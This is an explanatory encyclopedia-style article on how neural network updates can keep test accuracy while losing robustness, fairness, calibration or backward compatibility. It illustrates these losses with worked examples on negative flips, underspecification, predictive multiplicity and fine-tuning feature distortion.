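# Non-functional regression in neural networks: updates that keep accuracy and lose robustness, fairness or safety

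## Neural network updates and what accuracy tests measure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Networks sort photographs, flag suspicious card payments, read medical scans and write text, and the organisations that run them replace them often. A new version can get as many test questions right as the old one and still be worse in some other respect: easier to fool, less fair between groups of people, too confident in its wrong answers, or more likely to give dangerous advice. Software engineers call a step backwards after a change a regression. When the loss falls on some quality other than accuracy, it is a non-functional regression. (The statistical method of the same name, which fits a curve to data, is unrelated.)

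### Weights, training and the test set

A neural network consists of layers of small processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a new number on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose early layers pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These intermediate features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without programmers writing them. Once training ends, the weights and the wiring between neurons fix how the network responds to any input.

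Training needs examples with known answers and a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the network's outputs are far from those answers. The usual procedure takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the rule in one line, which in words is:

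new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss)

If a weight is 0.80, the slope is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers the weight to 0.795. The procedure repeats this for the next batch, and usually goes through the whole collection of examples several times. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the network's random starting weights and on choices such as the learning rate.

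A large network can fit its training examples perfectly, including the ones with wrong labels, so its score on those examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Developers therefore hold some data back from training. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes the common split into training data, validation data for tuning settings such as the learning rate, and test data for judging the finished model. Accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the model answers correctly, so a model that labels 860 of 1,000 test photographs correctly has an accuracy of 86%.

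That figure estimates what users care about, which is the chance that the model will be right on future inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the two quantities separately. The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on the size of the test set. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of 86.03% on a paraphrase recognition task with about 400 held-out examples, and 90.76% on a duplicate question task with about 40,000. By the ordinary formula for sampling error, the first figure is uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points either way and the second by about 0.3, so a one-point gain on the small set may be luck. Adding more test data of the same kind does not correct for differences between the test set and future inputs, which usually exist to some degree.

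Accuracy is also an average over answers scored only as right or wrong, so misreading a stop sign lowers it as much as misreading a picture of a cat. A correct answer counts the same whether the model chose it by a narrow or a wide margin.

### Why teams replace a working model

An update is any change that replaces a deployed model with a new version. The most familiar reason for an update is that conditions have changed. For example, fraudsters change their methods, and a detector that a bank trained on last year's payments catches fewer of this year's thefts. The bank can retrain on newer data, but it has to collect and clean the data, pay for computing time and deploy the new model, which generally carries more risk than one with a track record. To decide when retraining is worthwhile, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide the cost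 *c* of one retraining by the product of the cost *e* of a mistake and the number *N* of predictions in a period. Suppose retraining costs $50,000 and the bank checks a million payments a month at $5 per mistake. The ratio is then 0.01, so retraining pays for itself within the month only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. In their classification setting, the error rate is one minus accuracy, so the calculation does not separately count a loss of robustness or fairness.

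Retraining a large language model from scratch is impractical for most changes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Developers instead fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on new data or towards a new objective. A company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or reward a chatbot for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Many developers keep fine-tuning after release to deal with problems that users have found.

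*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines repair as taking a set of inputs a model gets wrong and changing the model so that it gets them right. Some methods work on the whole network, for instance by generating more training images that resemble the failures and then fine-tuning on them. Others change a single badly trained layer or individual neurons. A method called Arachne looks for the weights that affect the failing inputs more than the inputs the model already handles, then searches for better values for those weights alone. Such a narrow edit should disturb less of the model's other behavior. However, the study cites interviews in which engineers said they didn't use repair methods because they doubted that the methods worked as well as advertised and feared damage to properties such as robustness and fairness.

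Compression aims instead to make a model smaller or faster while keeping it almost as good. It matters most on phones, sensors and other devices with little memory and processing power, the subject of *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), but it also saves money in data centres. Quantization, one form of compression, rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while four bits can represent only sixteen. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights, which would fill about 218 gibibytes at sixteen bits each. OpenAI stored more than 90% of them at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to 60.8 gibibytes and allows the model to fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

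Pruning deletes weights from a network. Deleting the individual weights that seem to matter least leaves gaps throughout the network, which then runs efficiently only on special hardware. Deleting whole neurons or layers leaves a smaller network that can run faster on ordinary chips. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) describes a common way to combine the two methods, in which developers prune a large model and then use the original as the teacher for the pruned version, because training a small student from scratch would cost too much.

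Finally, a team may replace the old network with one that has a new architecture, meaning a different arrangement of layers and connections. Xie and colleagues replaced a 12-layer language model with 110 million weights with a related 24-layer model with 340 million. Accuracy rose from 83.82% to 86.10% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also list smaller ways two versions can differ, even just in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

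### Regression in ordinary software

In ordinary software, a regression is a bug that stops a feature from working after a change. For example, a programmer might correct how an online shop rounds sales tax and cause the refund page, which uses the same routine, to pay out the wrong amount. Regressions are common, and programmers usually guard against them with regression testing, which means re-running the tests that the earlier version passed after each change. Unit tests check one component at a time, and integration tests check that components work together. When programmers fix a bug, it is good practice to add a test that would catch it if it returned, so the collection of tests grows over time. Large projects run the collection automatically every night or after every change. If the full collection takes too long, they select the tests relevant to the altered code or run the most important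 ones first.

When a test fails, engineers can search the program's history for the change that caused it. They test the version halfway between the last good one and the bad one to see which half contains the fault, then repeat the process on that half. Searching a thousand changes this way takes about ten tests.

A performance regression is subtler because the program still gives the right answers but runs slower or uses more memory than before. Tests that check only the answers still pass, so engineers have to measure speed and memory directly to catch it. They also have to decide how large a change counts as a loss, because measurements vary from run to run. A search that took 200 milliseconds last week and 205 today may not have slowed down at all, but one that now takes 400 almost certainly has. Of all the faults in ordinary software, this one most resembles the losses that can follow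 an update to a neural network, because the usual test passes and engineers find the loss only if they measure another quality and set a threshold for it.

Engineers distinguish between functional and non-functional requirements. A functional requirement specifies what a system must do. For example, a ticket machine must print a ticket once the passenger has paid. A non-functional requirement specifies how well, or under what conditions, the system must do it. The ticket machine might have to print the ticket within three seconds, in freezing weather, and without exposing the card number.

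Researchers disagree about whether a learned model's accuracy is a functional or non-functional property. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as functional, and robustness, fairness, efficiency and interpretability as non-functional. A later literature review, *Classification, Challenges, and Automated Approaches to Handle Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), found 30 non-functional requirements in 69 studies and included accuracy among them because earlier work had. Accuracy was the most studied, with 53 studies, compared with 36 for robustness and 19 for fairness. Both usages are defensible, but treating accuracy as functional is more useful for describing updates because it separates the property that teams routinely check from those that may decline while they check it.

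### What changes when the program is learned

A programmer who edits the tax routine in an online shop's software can list the other parts of the program that call it, and can be fairly sure that the login page is unaffected. This is not possible with a neural network, because it has no separate sets of weights for cats and dogs, and the same weight helps determine the output for many unrelated inputs. Retraining can alter every weight at once. Even a repair to a few neurons changes the values that later layers receive, including for inputs the engineer was not trying to fix. So no one can assume that any of the old behaviour has survived an update without testing it. Xie and colleagues likewise point out that a network has no separable components for a traditional unit test to isolate.

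Two networks can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks with the same architecture, both trained on a standard image collection called ImageNet. Only their random starting weights differed. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the held-out images. Replacing one with the other would leave the accuracy figure unchanged, because the new mistakes and the new successes cancel out, but a user might well notice the mistakes. The paper gives the example of photo software whose improved version mislabels pictures that the old version had right. Each new mistake on a familiar photograph feels like a step back, regardless of the change in average accuracy.

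Re-running the old test set is still worthwhile as a kind of regression test, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to collect, and its results are usually reduced to one number. Learned models also need other tests, partly because nobody has labeled the right answer for many inputs.

### Robustness, group fairness and calibration

Robustness is the degree to which a model stays correct when its input is slightly disturbed. For example, a car's camera system that reads a speed-limit sign in sunshine should also read it through fog or with a sticker on one corner. You et al. express robustness as the probability of a correct answer when the disturbance stays within a fixed size. The disturbance can be accidental, as with fog, or come from an attacker looking for the most damaging one.

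Group fairness means that a model treats different groups of people alike. Testers check it by choosing a rate and comparing it between groups. A phone's face lock that wrongly rejects the owner in 1% of attempts in one group and 5% in another fails this test, however accurate it is overall. The choice of rate matters, and Zhang and colleagues found no firm consensus on which definition of fairness to use.

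Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. (In work on compression, the word often refers instead to the sample data used to choose which weights to round or remove.) Two diagnostic models may have the same accuracy, each correct for about 80 patients in 100, but the first has a stated confidence of 80% for every patient and the second 99%. A doctor who orders a second test whenever confidence falls below 90% would retest every patient with the first model but none with the second, and so would miss the second model's errors.

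## What counts as a non-functional regression

Almost every update changes some of a model's answers, so a team needs a rule for deciding when a change is a loss. The rule compares the old and new versions on the same test, using two measurements. Let *A* be accuracy and *Q* some other property, scored so that higher is better. An update causes a non-functional regression in *Q* when both of these conditions hold:

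A(new) ≥ A(old) − δ

Q(new) < Q(old) − τ

Here δ (delta) is the largest fall in accuracy that the team treats as no change, and τ (tau) is the largest fall in *Q* that it will accept. Suppose an update to a model that reads road signs lowers its accuracy from 90% to 89.8% and its robust accuracy from 60% to 55%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under the worst alteration found within a fixed limit. With δ at 0.5 percentage points and τ at 2, both conditions hold, so the update has caused a regression in robustness. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, the robustness loss would matter just as much, but the usual accuracy test would already have caught the bad update.

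For a fairness gap or a calibration error, lower is better, so *Q* is the negative of the measurement. If a gap widens from 2 points to 6, *Q* falls from −2 to −6. The team also has to specify whether it is measuring the model, the data or the whole system. When Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, asked ten practitioners where such properties belong, eight named the model, four the whole software system and two the data, with some giving more than one answer. This choice can determine whether an update counts as a regression. If a chatbot's new model produces dangerous advice more often but a separate filter blocks all of it, the model has regressed but the product has not.

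The tolerances matter because measurements vary. With τ at zero, chance alone would flag about half of all harmless updates. A loose τ lets small losses add up. If τ is 2 points, ten successive updates could each lose 1.9 points and pass, taking robust accuracy from 60% to 41%. A team can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the last one. It should also set both tolerances before it sees any results, because a team under pressure to release a finished model can nearly always find a tolerance that lets it pass.

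### Losses on average and losses on single inputs

*A* and *Q* are usually averages, and an average can rise while results on some inputs get worse. Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test inputs that are negative flips.

Take a test of 1,000 inputs, of which the old model answers 900 correctly. The update breaks 40 of those and fixes 50 others:

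| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 inputs from 90% to 91%, with a negative flip rate of 4%, meaning that 4% of the inputs go from right to wrong. If each input comes from a different user, 40 people see an error they did not have before. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate (inputs that go from wrong to right) minus the negative flip rate, here 5 − 4 = 1 point. An update that fixed ten inputs and broke none would produce the same rise.

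Published rates use different denominators. You et al. give one formula that divides by all inputs and another that divides only by the inputs the old model got right. In the example, these give similar rates of 4% and 4.4%. But if the old model had been right on only 200 inputs and the update broke 40 of them, the rates would be 4% and 20%.

The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so accurate models tend to have low rates regardless of which model they replace. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models made mistakes independently. In the example, the expected rate is 90% × 9% = 8.1%, so the relative rate is about 49%. They also trained a small image network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet. The copies had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but replacing one with the other produced negative flips on 6.44%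 of the images, or about one in eleven of those the old copy had classified correctly. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on about 3% of the images.

A single flip can do harm that average accuracy does not show. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio et al., 2024) gives the example of malware detection, where a negative flip can mean that the new detector accepts a malicious program the old one stopped. You et al. describe doctors who are used to one diagnostic model and misdiagnose patients because its replacement fails where they don't expect it to. You et al. therefore treat backward compatibility, the absence of such new errors, as a separate property alongside robustness and fairness.

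Backward compatibility fits the definition if *Q* is 100% minus the negative flip rate. The old model compared with itself scores 100%, and the new model in the example scores 96%. With τ at 2 points, this 4-point drop makes the update a regression even though accuracy went up. Negative flips can also be counted under attack, which Angioni and colleagues call robustness negative flips, or separately for each group of people. If the flips fall more heavily on one group, the regression is unfair.

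### Forgetting, drift and accepted trade-offs

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It overlaps so much with negative flips that Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure it with the same formula, counting the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Averages can hide forgetting just as they hide negative flips. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model with about four billion weights on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net change of +0.05 points. In another experiment, a smaller model lost about two points of average accuracy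 on such tasks, while more than 10% of its previously correct answers became wrong.

Forgetting, however, requires the new model to have been trained from the old one. The two copies of ResNet-18 started from separate random weights, so the later copy had nothing to forget, yet on 6.44% of the images it was wrong where the earlier copy had been right. A model can also become easier to fool or more overconfident while keeping every correct answer on ordinary inputs, which is a non-functional regression without forgetting in the usual sense.

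Nor does a flip prove that a model has lost knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, some answers are lucky guesses that later turn into unlucky ones. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that flip this way as

(1 − old accuracy) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

where *k* is the number of options. On a four-option test with 60% accuracy before and after, guessing alone would produce negative flips on about 5.3% of the questions. The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know, and guesses afresh each time. Sometimes the knowledge is still there but hard to get out. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming may answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which makes the answer difficult to extract. Someone studying what a model knows should correct for these effects. Someone deciding whether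 to release it mostly should not, because a user who gets a wrong or unusable answer is no better off for knowing the cause.

Drift is a change in the world while the model stays the same, as when fraudsters adopt new methods and a bank's detector becomes less accurate. An update often follows drift, so a comparison over time mixes their effects. Suppose the old image model had a robust accuracy of 60% on last year's photographs and has 52% on this year's, while the new model has 55% on this year's. Drift lowered robust accuracy by eight points and the update raised it by three, but comparing the old model's score from last year with the new model's score from this year would suggest a regression of five points. Running both versions on the same current data separates the two effects, which is a good reason to keep the old version after replacing it.

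In a trade-off, people foresee a loss and accept it in exchange for something else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers could change its least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This would lead to more unnecessary scans and lower overall accuracy, but the system would catch more cancers, and a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra scan. A company might likewise accept a three-point loss of robustness so that a model fits on a phone.

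The loss is calculated the same way whether or not anyone intended it. The phone company's decision is a trade-off because the company named the loss in advance and set τ at three points for a stated reason. If it had discovered the loss after compression and then raised τ to match, the result would have been an ordinary regression, justified after the fact. Even an honest trade-off commits only the people who made it, and the patients or borrowers harmed by the loss may have had no say.

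### The dispute over the word "non-functional"

Many software engineers class fairness and robustness as non-functional properties, which describe how well a system does something rather than what it does. The survey *Software Fairness* (2022) classes fairness this way, and so do You and colleagues. On this view, a lending model's function is to predict from an application whether the applicant will repay. A fair model and an unfair one both do that, perhaps with equal accuracy. The unfairness usually can't be seen in a single refusal, only by comparing rates across many applicants.

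The opposing argument is that the bank wants the model to find people who will repay, and a model that refuses 5% of creditworthy men and 20% of creditworthy women does that job badly for women. It seems wrong to call this a shortfall in a secondary quality of a model that otherwise "works", especially if the law forbids the bank to use such a model at all.

Research on ordinary software gives this side some support. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) classified 530 requirements labelled non-functional in 11 industrial specifications. About 75% of them described what the system must do, such as decoding a message on a railway line within a set time. They concluded that engineers could treat many of these like functional requirements. The study shows that the label is often applied loosely, but it doesn't settle where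 fairness belongs, since the sample came from five companies and concerned conventional software.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies more directly to learned models. They sorted 283 reported cases of harm into types of functional failure, including poor robustness to changing conditions and failure under deliberate attack. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the list. Raji and colleagues do not extend it to unfairness as such. They consider it too broad to define functionality as meeting the expectations of everyone concerned, because that would bring in wider ethical questions. Their argument therefore applies to the lending model only where unequal treatment consists of wrong answers, as when the bank rejects women who would have repaid.

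Calling a regression "non-functional" can affect whether a model goes on sale. Raji and colleagues argue that people can weigh the costs and benefits of a product that works, but that a product that doesn't work has no place on the market. A team that regards a robustness loss as a functional failure will therefore tend to block the release, while a team that regards it as non-functional will tend to negotiate. The label can also lower a requirement's priority. Eckhardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which non-functional requirements were vague, unquantified and sometimes ignored. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo et al., 2019) also describes one of those studies, in which researchers interviewed 14 developers at two organisations and found that functional requirements took precedence at both.

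The definition is the same under either name, since *A*, *Q* and the tolerances do not change. "Non-functional" reasonably describes what an accuracy test leaves out, but it is a poor guide to how much a loss matters, so whether a loss blocks a release should depend on the size of the harm.

### Hard cases

Some updates look better or worse depending on the choice of *Q*. Suppose accuracy goes from 80% to 90% and robust accuracy from 60% to 62%. Out of 1,000 inputs, the old model gets 800 right and keeps 600 of those under attack, or 75%. The new model gets 900 right and keeps 620, or 69%. The update is an improvement in robust accuracy but a six-point regression in the share of correct answers that survive attack. Zhang et al. define robustness as the difference between correctness with and without disturbance, which grows from 20 points to 28 in this example. You et al. offer measures that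 give opposite results here. Their definition of robustness is a form of robust accuracy, while the attack success rate in their experiments counts the correct answers an attack can break, and would rise from 20% to 28% of inputs.

Robust accuracy is the better default because a developer can raise the surviving share by making the model worse. If a developer made the old model answer wrongly on the 200 inputs that an attack could break, accuracy would fall to 60% and robust accuracy would stay at 60%, but the surviving share would rise from 75% to 100%. The surviving share is still useful as a warning to anyone who judges security by the headline accuracy, because the new model's 90% overstates its performance under attack by more than the old model's 80% did. So the update does not regress in robust accuracy, though it may have made some inputs easier to attack.

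A fairness gap can also mislead by closing only because the better-served group does worse, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down. Suppose a cancer screening model catches 90% of cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients, and an update changes the figures to 75% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so the update counts as a success if *Q* is the gap. But the updated model catches no larger share of cancers in Black patients, and if 1% of patients have the disease, it misses 150 more cancers among every 100,000 white patients. Those misses would lower accuracy for white patients by only 0.15 points, and 150 fewer false alarms in the same group would offset the drop.

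Giving each group's rate its own *Q* and tolerance solves this. The fall from 90% to 75% then counts as a regression, whatever happens to the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that fairness reports tend to reduce two groups' rates to a single difference, which hides such a fall. They recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates.

Some losses to the better-served group, however, are necessary for another group's gain, which makes them trade-offs rather than levelling down. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, the methods raised the chosen rate for the worse-served group and lowered it for the other. If a clinic can follow up only a fixed number of patients, finding more cancers in one group may mean inviting fewer people from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that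 are unnecessary for anyone else's gain. When a loss is necessary, reporting a separate rate for each group at least lets the clinic see how much each one gains or loses.

The last difficulty is judging a drop that is no larger than the difference between two training runs. Li, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, retrained networks on three small image collections, changing only the random seed, and found an average regression rate of 1.53%. Suppose a team retrains its old model five times with different seeds and gets robust accuracies between 58.9% and 61.1%, and the copy in service is the one that scored 61.1%. After the team adds new training data, the updated model scores 59.4%, which is lower than the copy in service but within the old model's range.

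The 1.7-point drop is no reason to blame the new data, since retraining on the old data could have done the same. But the five copies are different models, and users had the best one. If τ is 1 point, the replacement is a regression for those users, provided that the test is large enough to measure the drop reliably. A loss therefore still counts as a regression when it comes from variation between runs. Training several copies of the new model and releasing one that passes may be an easy fix, but this is rarely possible for the largest language models, where a single run can take months.

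Error in the test itself makes the loss uncertain. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, with 40 broken and 50 fixed, the one-point gain in accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The new model may therefore be no more accurate than the old one on future inputs, although it certainly made 40 new errors on the test inputs.

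## Why equal accuracy does not imply equal robustness or fairness

An accuracy test cannot rule out a non-functional regression, because many different sets of weights give a network the same test accuracy. Networks with these different weights can behave differently on inputs that are rare in the test set or missing from it, such as deliberately altered images or the voices of a small minority. Ordinary training and model selection are based on average performance on typical inputs, so they do little to favour weights that also handle unusual inputs well. An update can therefore replace weights that handle these inputs well with weights that handle them badly, without changing the measured accuracy.

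A group that makes up a small share of the test set affects overall accuracy little more than a group that is absent from it. For example, if a group supplies 5% of the test inputs and its accuracy falls by ten percentage points, overall accuracy falls by half a point, and a gain of about 0.53 points on the other inputs cancels that out.

The argument shows that such losses are possible, but not that they are common. It also stops applying to a property once a team measures that property and uses it to choose between models. Its practical importance depends on how much equally accurate models differ in such properties.

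### An example with two features

Suppose each input has a label of +1 or −1 and consists of two numbers, a strong feature equal to the label and a weak feature equal to 0.1 times the label. One model outputs the sign of the strong feature, and another outputs the sign of the weak feature. Both models have an accuracy of 100%.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2. For an input labelled +1, the worst shift lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which is still positive, and the weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The same happens with the signs reversed for inputs labelled −1. The model that uses the strong feature therefore keeps a robust accuracy of 100%, while the model that uses the weak feature has a robust accuracy of 0%.

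Most models would use both features. Let a model multiply the strong feature by a weight *a* and the weak feature by a weight *b*, both positive, and answer with the sign of the sum. For an input labelled +1:

ordinary sum = a + 0.1b

sum after the worst shift = 0.8a − 0.1b

The ordinary sum is always positive, so every pair of positive weights gives 100% accuracy. The shifted sum is positive only if *b* is less than eight times *a*, so only some of these equally accurate pairs are robust.

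In this example, training that starts with both weights at zero produces a robust model. The slope of the loss is ten times as steep for *a* as for *b*, so *a* becomes ten times as large as *b*. But an update can undo this. Suppose the deployed model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and its owner fine-tunes it on data from a faulty device that recorded every strong feature as zero. Only *b* can change, because the strong feature is always zero in this data. If *b* grows to 30, the new model handles the faulty device, which the old one could not, and still gets every ordinary input right. But the sum after the worst shift is now 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, so robust accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%.

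Training from scratch does not always produce good solutions either. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed mathematically that even on easy tasks, where one would expect training to succeed, it can lead simple classifiers to rely on spurious features. These features, such as the background of a photograph, go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

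### Retraining with only the seed changed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is an epidemic in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 20% a day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with five days. Early case counts therefore can't distinguish the two versions, even though under the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the ten-day version and about 15% in the five-day version.

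D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Replacing a copy one standard deviation above that second average with one the same distance below it would lower accuracy on pixelated images by nearly five points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs would hardly change. The spread depended on the type of corruption, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do best on corrupted ones.

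More data and a larger network raised accuracy without removing the variation. A network pretrained on about 300 million images reached 86.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Across 30 fine-tuned copies that differed only in their seeds and the initial weights of the last layer, the standard deviation of accuracy was again about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

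D'Amour and colleagues also found differences in calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They compared two of ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The two were almost equally well calibrated on four camera types from the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that the training data did not include.

D'Amour and colleagues' evidence on groups of people is more mixed. Ten copies of a skin-disease model varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall, but chance could explain most of this because some groups were small. Their evidence from language models is firmer. They made 100 versions of BERT and tested them on working out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They also measured how closely each version's choices followed the actual share of women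 in different occupations, even where the sentence settled the answer. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a model did not need the stereotypes to do the task well.

This differs from a case in which the shortcut raises accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks reflect a doctor's judgement, a model that ignored them would score worse on that data, and every retrained copy would tend to share the defect. When equally accurate copies do differ, the team can find a better one without losing accuracy.

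The strongest recent evidence on fairness comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model six times on 460 hours of recorded reading. Every run began from the same weights, so the random seed mainly affected the order of the recordings and which connections training switched off at random. The share of words the model got wrong differed between runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice.

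The model performed worst for Black speakers, and their error rates spanned 4.68 points across the six runs. The interval usually reported from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it reflects the choice of test recordings but not the randomness in training. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how coarsely the model summarised the sound. In a balanced comparison, the random seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and coarseness for 8.3%. Coarseness mattered far more than the seed for gaps by age and gender.

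The effect was weaker with more training data. The seed produced more variation than coarseness did on 23 of 30 combinations of group and fairness measure with 460 hours of speech, but on only six with 960 hours of more varied speech. The study covers one family of models and estimates the spread from few runs, so its exact figures may not apply to other systems.

This kind of variation also makes it harder to show that an update is an improvement. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this point to medical imaging.

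### Equally accurate models and conflicting decisions

Accuracy is an average over many cases, so models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it is the subject of *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Researchers call a set of such models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. If the reference is the deployed model and the tolerance is δ, every update that keeps accuracy within δ of the deployed model's produces another member of the set.

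Discrepancy and ambiguity measure how much such a choice can matter. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) credits both measures to Marx and colleagues. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one competing model replaced the current one. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and considers every model within one percentage point of its current model's accuracy. If the most disruptive replacement would reverse 80 decisions, discrepancy is 8%. If 200 applicants would get a different decision from at least one of the models, ambiguity is 20%. Those 200 people have reason to ask why the bank used its current model, a problem that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes for lending and criminal justice.

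Two models can even agree on every yes-or-no answer and still give the same person different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%, although their final classifications are identical. Replacing one model with the other would cause no negative flips, but a lender that set interest rates by the risk estimate would charge that borrower a very different rate after the update.

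Choosing among equally accurate models can also improve fairness. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) develops methods for sampling such models and finding the fairest, for instance by comparing how often each group receives a favourable decision.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Random seeds make the outcome of an update unpredictable. Fine-tuning can also harm a model consistently, by changing the features that the new data uses and leaving the others unchanged.

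A network adapted to a new task has a feature extractor, which turns the input into features, and a head, the last layer, which combines the features into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains both parts. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods, first in a simplified mathematical model and then in real networks.

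In a small example of the mechanism, the correct answer for an input (x, y) is x + y. The extractor computes *p*x + *q*y, where *p* and *q* both start at 1, and the head multiplies the result by *v*, which starts at 0. In the new training data, y is always zero. Linear probing raises *v* to 1, which makes the model correct on every input, including those where y is not zero.

Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *p* together until their product is 1. With very small steps, *v* ends at about 0.79 and *p* at about 1.27. Because y was always zero in training, *q* stays at 1. The model is exactly right on its training data, but it counts y at only 79% of its proper value, because training matched the head to the changed *p* while *q* stayed the same.

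Kumar and colleagues then tested image networks on ten collections that differed from the fine-tuning data. Full fine-tuning gave higher average accuracy than linear probing on ordinary test data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on the shifted collections (59.3% against 66.2%). The contrast was larger for a network adapted to ImageNet, where full fine-tuning scored two points higher than linear probing on ordinary photographs but 18 points lower on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. Full fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten collections, both of which other researchers had built to resemble the original test data closely.

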